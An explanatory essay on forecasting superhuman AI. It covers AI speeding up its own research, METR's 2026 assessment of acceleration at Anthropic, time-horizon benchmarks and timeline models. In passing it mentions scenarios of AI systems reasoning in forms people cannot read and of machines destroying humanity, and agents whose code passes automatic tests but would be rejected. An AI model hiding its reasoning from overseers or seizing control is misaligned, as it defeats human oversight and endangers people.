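People who expect an explosion reply that better software reduces the compute needed for each experiment at a given level of ability, so the same chips can run more of them. Researchers who can think for the equivalent of a year between experiments should also choose them better and learn more from each. And small experiments often predict the results of large ones, as with the scaling laws for pretraining loss. These are good reasons to doubt the most extreme case, in which extra thinking adds almost nothing, but no one has measured how far a very large amount of thinking could reduce the need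 for experiments.

Another reply is that better AI models earn money, which can buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in a fuller version of their model and think it could help sustain an acceleration. But it works more slowly than software improvements because factories have to make the chips and data centres need electricity.

#### Work that only people can do

People can be a bottleneck too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes greater efficiency, which gives more AI research from the same chips, from greater capability, which reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. If every project needs all its tasks, greater efficiency soon stops helping. When people have to do a tenth of the work and can't speed it up, even instant AI workers could make the project at most ten times as fast. The paper's model leaves out the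 computing needed for experiments, which would be an additional limit.

AI may also run out of the kinds of improvements it is good at making. Suppose training has two steps that each use half the computing, and AI systems can improve only the second. Even if they cut that step's computing to zero, the total falls by only half. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a *growth spurt*, because progress speeds up for a while and then slows again. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in making existing code run faster, and least in designing new kinds of model.

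### The strength of the loop in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration *self-sustaining* if AI can keep speeding up its own progress without any increase in people or chips. This happens when the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

(return to research) × (effect of ability on research effort) × (effect of efficiency on ability) > 1

Cunningham and colleagues take the first number, λ/β, to be 1. For the third, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index. Judging by past models, tripling efficiency raises a model's score by about 7 points. To keep the loop going, those 7 points would have to triple research effort, which requires a gain of about 15 per cent per point. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate the actual gain at about 9 per cent per point, which would not quite double research effort over 7 points. They conclude that AI progress isn't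 yet self-sustaining, but add that the gain per point has been rising.

The 9 per cent is the weakest number in the calculation. In a METR survey, technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic reported about 4 times for its staff with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's engineers also added about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. METR's Thomas Kwa infers from this that coding agents have more than doubled what Anthropic's researchers achieve, though some of his colleagues disagree. If researchers used to spend half their time on code, and every result needs a fixed amount of code and other work, even instant coding could only double both their results and their code. An eightfold increase means that people now write more code for each result, and the extra code may be worth less.

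The effect can also be estimated from spending. Older data suggest that raising the index by one point has about the same effect as running 15 to 30 per cent more copies of the model. If companies divide their research budgets sensibly, the loop becomes self-sustaining at the 30 per cent figure only when they spend just over half of those budgets on running AI workers. At 15 per cent, even the entire budget would fall slightly short. Nobody outside the companies knows the current share, but it is rising fast. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

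### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most direct evidence on step 4 comes from an investigation that a small team from METR carried out between 12 August and 29 October 2026. Anthropic gave the team internal data on its training runs, computing, staff and unreleased models, and let it interview about 15 employees. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports as its main result that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index.

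METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training doesn't explain the change. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, although other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so on this estimate Anthropic would still have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before without the extra help from AI.

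Few people had expected such a large speed-up so soon. In METR's survey *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts gave a median 20 per cent chance that progress would speed up threefold by 2029, and forecasters with strong records gave it 8 per cent. The survey measured progress in effective computing, so its threefold threshold isn't directly comparable with the 1.9 figure. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

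The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it assumes that the method of analysis is right. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison.

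Progress can also speed up without AI doing any research. Epoch AI found that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models on three measures of ability, but found no acceleration on a fourth. Reasoning models appeared at about the time developers began using more reinforcement learning and more computing after training. New methods like these can speed up progress for a few years without contributing to the next improvement.

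#### Twelve times as productive, twice as fast

In informal polls, employees with access to Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double the figure they gave for an earlier model a few months before. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and speeding up one employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

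Both figures can still be right. Suppose researchers spend half of a project on work that AI makes 12 times as fast, and the other half waiting for experiments that take as long as before. The project then takes ½ + ½ × 1/12, or 54 per cent, of its original time, so it is finished about 1.8 times as fast. The even split is invented, but it shows how a large gain for individuals can shrink to roughly a doubling for the company. Even if AI made the work instantaneous, this project would be finished only twice as fast.

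METR saw no evidence that a shortage of ideas, computing power or data would stop progress in the next twelve months, but it isn't confident, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. Anthropic was still adding computing power during the year, so a doubling in that period shows that AI is speeding up research but doesn't establish that progress would keep accelerating if the supply of chips stopped growing.

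#### What outsiders cannot check

Anthropic had the right to remove private information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative because it didn't want to help its competitors go faster. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the removals make METR's work harder to check, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

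Despite the redactions, METR disagreed with Anthropic on some points. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR also said that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration.

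A more serious limit for step 4 is that the 1.9 figure covers only *well-specified* tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's warning that progress on messier tasks may not have sped up as much. An earlier post in METR's *Notes*, from March 2026, gives a reason to take this seriously. It reported that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the code from recent agents that had passed the automatic tests. Cunningham and colleagues allow for a similarly narrow acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at improving algorithms but not at most other work. Such a system would not be superhuman in the broad sense, although it might later help people build one that was.

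Anthropic's researchers also still run the research. They told METR that AI speeds them up mainly as an assistant, and that the models had not yet made any highly significant independent contributions to the most important stages of training. But METR saw signs that independent contributions would soon matter more.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

A public contest gives some evidence of what agents can contribute without that human direction. In the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Each record builds on the published code of earlier ones, and between 2024 and the end of 2025 the best time fell from 45 minutes to under three. In April 2026, METR separated the contributions of AI agents from those of people and found that the agents had added little.

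The contest should suit agents well because an experiment takes a few minutes, the score is a single number, and anyone can read the code behind earlier records. If agents contributed little even here, they were probably not making major discoveries on their own in larger and slower experiments. But the public record includes only successful ideas, so it doesn't show how many attempts people or agents needed. The contest also covers only pretraining, and a trick that saves time on a model with 124 million parameters may not help one a thousand times as large.

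Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot picks the apples within its reach and leaves the higher ones to people. It saves a lot of work at first, but unless it gets taller, it has little to do once the low apples are gone. The speedrun may have had few easy improvements left because skilled people had been working on it for almost two years. An agent could add more to a newer project.

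The speedrun result also predates the Anthropic investigation by about half a year, and several much more capable models appeared in between. Even so, the two findings are compatible, because a tool can double the pace of a team that knows what to try yet add little when it has to find the ideas by itself. The most important missing measurement for step 4 is therefore how much current agents can contribute to a large training run when nobody tells them what to try.

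## How a belief about replication turns into a date

Someone who accepts all four steps of the argument for superhuman AI still doesn't have a date for it. To get one, a forecaster has to put numbers on the belief that machines can learn to do what human thinkers do. The belief affects the forecast in three places:

1. The probability that present methods are enough, meaning more pretraining and reinforcement learning of the kinds that companies already use.
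2. The computing, data and time that those methods still need.
3. The gap between AI that matches people and AI that clearly exceeds the best of them.

### A forecast with invented numbers

Suppose a forecaster wants the probability of superhuman AI by the end of 2030, and starts from these guesses:

| Possibility | Probability | Chance of superhuman AI by 2030 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present methods suffice | 40% | 70% | 28% |
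| Human abilities are learnable, but only with new methods | 40% | 10% | 4% |
| Human abilities are not learnable at a feasible cost | 20% | 0% | 0% |

The products add up to 32 per cent.

The 70 per cent already includes beliefs about resources and about the gap between human-level and superhuman AI. It might come from an 87.5 per cent chance that companies can afford human-level AI in time, multiplied by an 80 per cent chance that superhuman AI follows before the end of 2030. A colleague might agree with everything except the 80 per cent, and put it at 40 because a shortage of chips for experiments could slow the research. The 70 per cent then becomes 35, and the total falls from 32 to 18 per cent, even though the two people agree about what a model can learn from training.

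Tom Davidson made a similar change to a real forecast in 2023, when he updated Cotra's computing-based model to include the possibility that AI would speed up AI research. This moved the median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*

#### Counting the same evidence twice

Now suppose an AI system solves a set of unfamiliar puzzles. The forecaster thinks this was four times as likely to happen if present methods suffice as if human abilities are out of reach, and gives the case where new methods are needed a weight of two. Bayes' rule says to multiply each probability by its weight and divide by the sum:

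0.4 × 4 = 1.6, 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, which add up to 2.6

Present methods now have a probability of 1.6/2.6, or 62 per cent, and the other two possibilities have 31 and 8 per cent. The forecast for 2030 rises to 0.62 × 0.7 + 0.31 × 0.1, or about 46 per cent.

A month later the same system solves another set of puzzles. If the forecaster applies the same weights again, the forecast rises to 57 per cent, and it would rise to 63 after a third set. But a system that solves one set of puzzles may be almost certain to solve a similar set, whether or not its methods can lead to human-level AI. In that case the later results add no evidence, and the forecast should stay at 46 per cent.

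Real benchmarks partly overlap in what they measure. Claude Opus 5 improved much less on the private puzzle games of Witness than on ARC-AGI-3, so those two tests don't measure quite the same thing. But a forecaster who lists ten benchmarks on mathematics and coding probably has far fewer than ten independent pieces of evidence, because training on checkable answers raises scores on all ten.

### What surveys of researchers measure

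The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 researchers in March 2025. In it, 76 per cent said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

The 76 per cent is the share of researchers who doubted that current approaches would succeed, not the probability that those approaches will fail. A researcher who thinks success "unlikely" may still give it a 30 per cent chance. The figure doesn't give a date either, since someone among the 76 per cent could expect AGI by 2030 if they thought the missing ideas would come soon. The result also depends on what counts as a current approach. The survey came out a few months after the first reasoning models, and its respondents had not seen the mathematical proofs of 2026, most of which owe a good deal to reinforcement learning. The survey is good evidence that researchers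 were sceptical about scaling in early 2025, but a forecaster shouldn't copy its result into the first row of the table now.

Surveys that do ask for dates are sensitive to wording. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Taken together, they gave an even chance that unaided machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, and every *occupation* by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the 69-year gap can hardly reflect a considered view of what machines can learn. The date for tasks was also 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before.

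In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began regularly surveying a panel of experts and described three possible speeds of AI progress up to 2030. In the fastest, AI outperforms any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. The average expert expected 23 per cent of the panel to say in 2030 that this scenario was the closest to what had happened. Forecasters who work from trends in AI performance, many of whom rely on a measure from METR, are much more confident of such rapid progress.

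### Time horizons

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed to measure a model by the length of the tasks it can do, in human time. A model's 50 per cent *time horizon* is the time people typically take over tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how its staff find it:

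1. Skilled professionals attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. It estimates the times for some tasks without a reliable human attempt.
2. The model attempts each task six times.
3. A computer fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time.

The curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person takes, h is the model's horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If the horizon is four hours and b is 1, the model has an 80 per cent chance at a one-hour task and a 20 per cent chance at a sixteen-hour one.

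The horizon measures a task by how long it would take a person. A model usually finishes several times faster, so the horizon is not the length of time a model can work alone. Doing many short tasks also does not give a model a long horizon. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks, whereas debugging a complex system may take days because each repair reveals a new fault.

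In January, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) followed in November with a larger set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

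To get a date from this, a forecaster has to choose a horizon that would be long enough. Suppose it is one working year, or 2,000 hours. Going from 40 hours to 2,000 takes 5.6 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, models would reach that horizon in mid-2028, and at the long-run rate of 196 days, in late 2029. METR's data don't show that a one-year horizon on software tasks would make a system superhuman at anything else. That conclusion depends on a belief about how far success at such tasks carries over to the rest of human thinking.

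*METR Time Horizons*, a post on the faster trend, gives three ways to read it: models could master every benchmark task without reaching AGI, the pace could be temporary, or AGI could be on course for the late 2020s. The post predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of companies' computing and could no longer grow so fast. METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet, which makes a temporary burst somewhat less likely, but it has no bearing on whether models could master the benchmarks and still fall short of AGI.

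#### How precise are the horizons?

METR's estimates for individual models are very uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Only 31 of the 228 tasks METR used in January would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. *How to game the METR plot* objects that only 14 of the original tasks were between one and four hours long, the range where most of the progress in 2025 took place. Choices in the analysis also affect the estimates. Alexander Barry reported for METR (2026) that correcting one mistake had lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent.

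These are good reasons not to compare two models whose horizons are close together. They matter less for dates, because if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two moves the date by only 3.6 months. Errors that grow with task length would be more serious, since they would change the estimated doubling time.

#### Do the tasks resemble real work?

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the measure reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. A program must be able to score each task, which excludes most work that calls for judgement. The tasks involve no other people or agents, and few of them penalize mistakes. He also considers METR's sample of human testers too small and too closely connected to METR.

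In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the futurist Ramez Naam uses figures from inside Google and OpenAI to look at tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time in the companies' own work. These tasks would take a person about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after Naam adjusts the OpenAI figure for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Extrapolations of METR's chart give figures 41 times as high for Google and 33 times as high for OpenAI.

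Part of that gap arises because METR's testers start without knowing the project. An expert who knows it may be up to ten times as fast, so the same work counts as a shorter task inside a company. That could leave a factor of three or four unexplained. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the gap between METR's tasks and typical tasks inside AI companies at a factor of two or three.

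If the gap stayed constant, even a factor of 40 would delay the date by only 19 months (5.3 doublings at the current rate). Naam's more damaging claim is that the horizon for OpenAI's real work grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted. If that continued, the gap would keep widening and the dates would be years later. Five months at one company is a short record, though, and employees probably change the mix of tasks they give AI as they come to trust it with harder ones.

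The measure also varies widely with the kind of work. Redwood Research thinks models' horizons are about 20 times as long on software tasks whose results are easy to check as on METR's usual ones. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* finds that GPT-5.5 has a horizon of about three minutes when it has to answer without writing out any reasoning, and that frontier models' horizons under this condition have doubled only about once a year since 2019.

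Tasks that need judgement may matter most for forecasting superhuman AI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two that METR included in November. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's researchers found none of the tests useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Forecasters can extrapolate the software trend if they think more training will fix this, but should give that trend much less weight if they think judgement needs new methods.

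### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project is a nonprofit known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Its forecasters build a numerical model and revise it every few months. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved director Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The forecasters define full automation of coding as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

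In August, the AI Futures Project added a simpler method based on *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

months remaining = D × log₂((U_full − 1) / (U_now − 1))

D is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo guessed a current uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 at full automation and a doubling time of 5 months. That gives 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which puts full automation in the spring of 2028. He considered 1.04 roughly the lowest plausible current uplift. With that uplift and the same doubling time, full automation would take 44 months and arrive in the spring of 2030.

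The full model uses an S-shaped curve to describe the share of coding tasks that AI can do. The level at which the curve flattens out is a parameter, and it reflects an assumption about whether AI can learn every part of the work. If the curve flattened at exactly 100 per cent, people would always remain better at a few important tasks. The forecasters think this is unrealistic, so they set the level above 100 per cent, which means the curve crosses 100 per cent before it flattens.

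They also estimated the date of full coding automation from time horizons and from the revenue of AI companies, and all three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo took this as a reason for more confidence. But the methods are all based on the progress of the same few companies' models, and the forecasters concede that they may have unconsciously chosen parameters that fit their existing views. One of them, Brendan Halstead, thought the model's 70 per cent chance of full coding automation by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60.

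In January, Kwa showed that the original version depended heavily on a guess about one parameter, which sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the one before. Reasonable values for it put the automation of coding anywhere from 2028 to 2050. In February he published a simpler model with eight parameters, which, according to METR's summary, predicts that AI will do 99 per cent of AI research and development in about 2032.

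#### The November revision

On 10 November, the AI Futures Project brought its dates forward sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027, meaning AI that a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast among them, with a 50 per cent chance of the superhuman researcher before 2029.

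The main cause was METR's investigation at Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues infer from it that AI has already sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Even in the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of so large a speed-up by November had been less than 4 per cent.

A result this unlikely under a model can mean that either the model or the measurement is wrong. METR's range of plausible speed-ups was wide. Naam also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. A forecaster who started with strong reasons to expect a slower pace should therefore revise that estimate only partway toward the faster one.

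Lifland and colleagues support their new dates with several extrapolations, which put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between February 2027 and the middle of 2028. One extends METR's estimate, another extends employees' reports of how much AI helps them, and a third extends Anthropic's own figures on how much of its research AI can automate. If something unusual about Anthropic has distorted one of these, it has probably distorted the others, as with the puzzle sets in the invented forecast.

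The same caution applies to counting how many forecasters agree, because several who shorten their timelines after reading one report provide little more evidence than the report does. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) collects several alarmed statements from November and describes the people who made them as a small world. Ajeya Cotra of METR says that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. She also agrees with critics that the debate needs far more concrete evidence.

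### Dates from company leaders

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has moved almost as fast. In December 2025 he put AGI five to ten years away, and by May 2026 he was suggesting around 2030, according to Tom's Guide. He now says 2028 or 2029, partly because of progress with AI agents. He still thinks AGI requires continual learning and other missing abilities, so he doesn't simply expect larger versions of present systems to be enough. In the invented forecast, he would think it quite likely that new methods are needed but give them far more than a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2030. He has also admitted that he words some of his warnings urgently so that governments and economists will take them seriously, which is a reason to treat his dates with some care.

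Anthropic gave an even earlier date, predicting "powerful AI" by early 2027. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had described such a system as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tried to make the prediction precise enough to test, worked out what progress would be needed along the way, and judged the prediction unlikely to come true.

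Jensen Huang and Greg Brockman said that AGI had arrived with GPT-6 Astra. Without a definition of AGI, their claim can't change the forecast for superhuman AI. Someone could agree with them because Astra handles a wide range of tasks and still not change any number in the table.

### Why belief and date come apart

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks it would be surprising if training to predict text produced minds that think as people do. Yet in 2024 he told The Guardian that humanity's remaining time before machines destroy it looked more like five years than fifty. Kokotajlo's dates don't depend on a human-like process either. In *AI 2027*, the most advanced systems think in long lists of numbers that people cannot read.

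Other people accept that a machine could do everything a mind does but expect it to take a long time. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has long argued that people are themselves machines. For the 2018 book *Architects of Intelligence*, Martin Ford asked leading researchers by what year there would be at least a 50 percent chance that AGI exists. Brooks said 2200. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who also believes that a computer could reproduce the workings of a brain, said 2029. Yann LeCun has no doubt that machines will eventually surpass people, but he said in 2024 that human-level AI would take at least a decade and probably much longer, because he thinks language models are the wrong starting point.

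Brooks's and Kurzweil's dates for the arrival of AGI are 171 years apart, though the two don't disagree about whether a machine could think. Most forecasters differ over how much to expect from the methods that companies already have. Astral Codex Ten finds that current estimates for AGI mostly range from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and that later dates come from people who expect those methods to prove fruitless.

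### Deliberate slowdowns

The AI Futures Project's dates assume that companies go as fast as the technology allows. At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying a pretraining run by six weeks and would try a 14-day waiting period before using new models to improve future ones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Research continues during the delay, so the run can use better methods when it starts.

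A waiting period slows progress more because it applies to every new model and directly delays the use of AI to improve AI. If Anthropic's 14-day wait applied throughout the period of rapid progress, Lifland expects the full automation of AI research to arrive about two weeks later and the automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. With the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends requiring by law, the first delay would be about two months and the second about three and a half to five months. These figures are medians of very wide distributions, and they come from the same model under which the METR report's results were unexpected.

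Longer delays would need agreements between countries. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that in July the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making companies more open and spreading power among more companies and countries. Lifland argues that making superintelligence safe takes many years, much longer than the United States' lead over China, so the United States would lose its lead if it slowed down that much alone.

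A forecast of what will happen has to include the chance of such an agreement. Suppose the 46 per cent in the invented example assumes no deliberate slowdown, and the forecaster sees a 30 per cent chance of a treaty that would keep superhuman AI from arriving before 2031. The forecast is then 0.7 × 0.46, or about 32 per cent, the same as before the first puzzle result.
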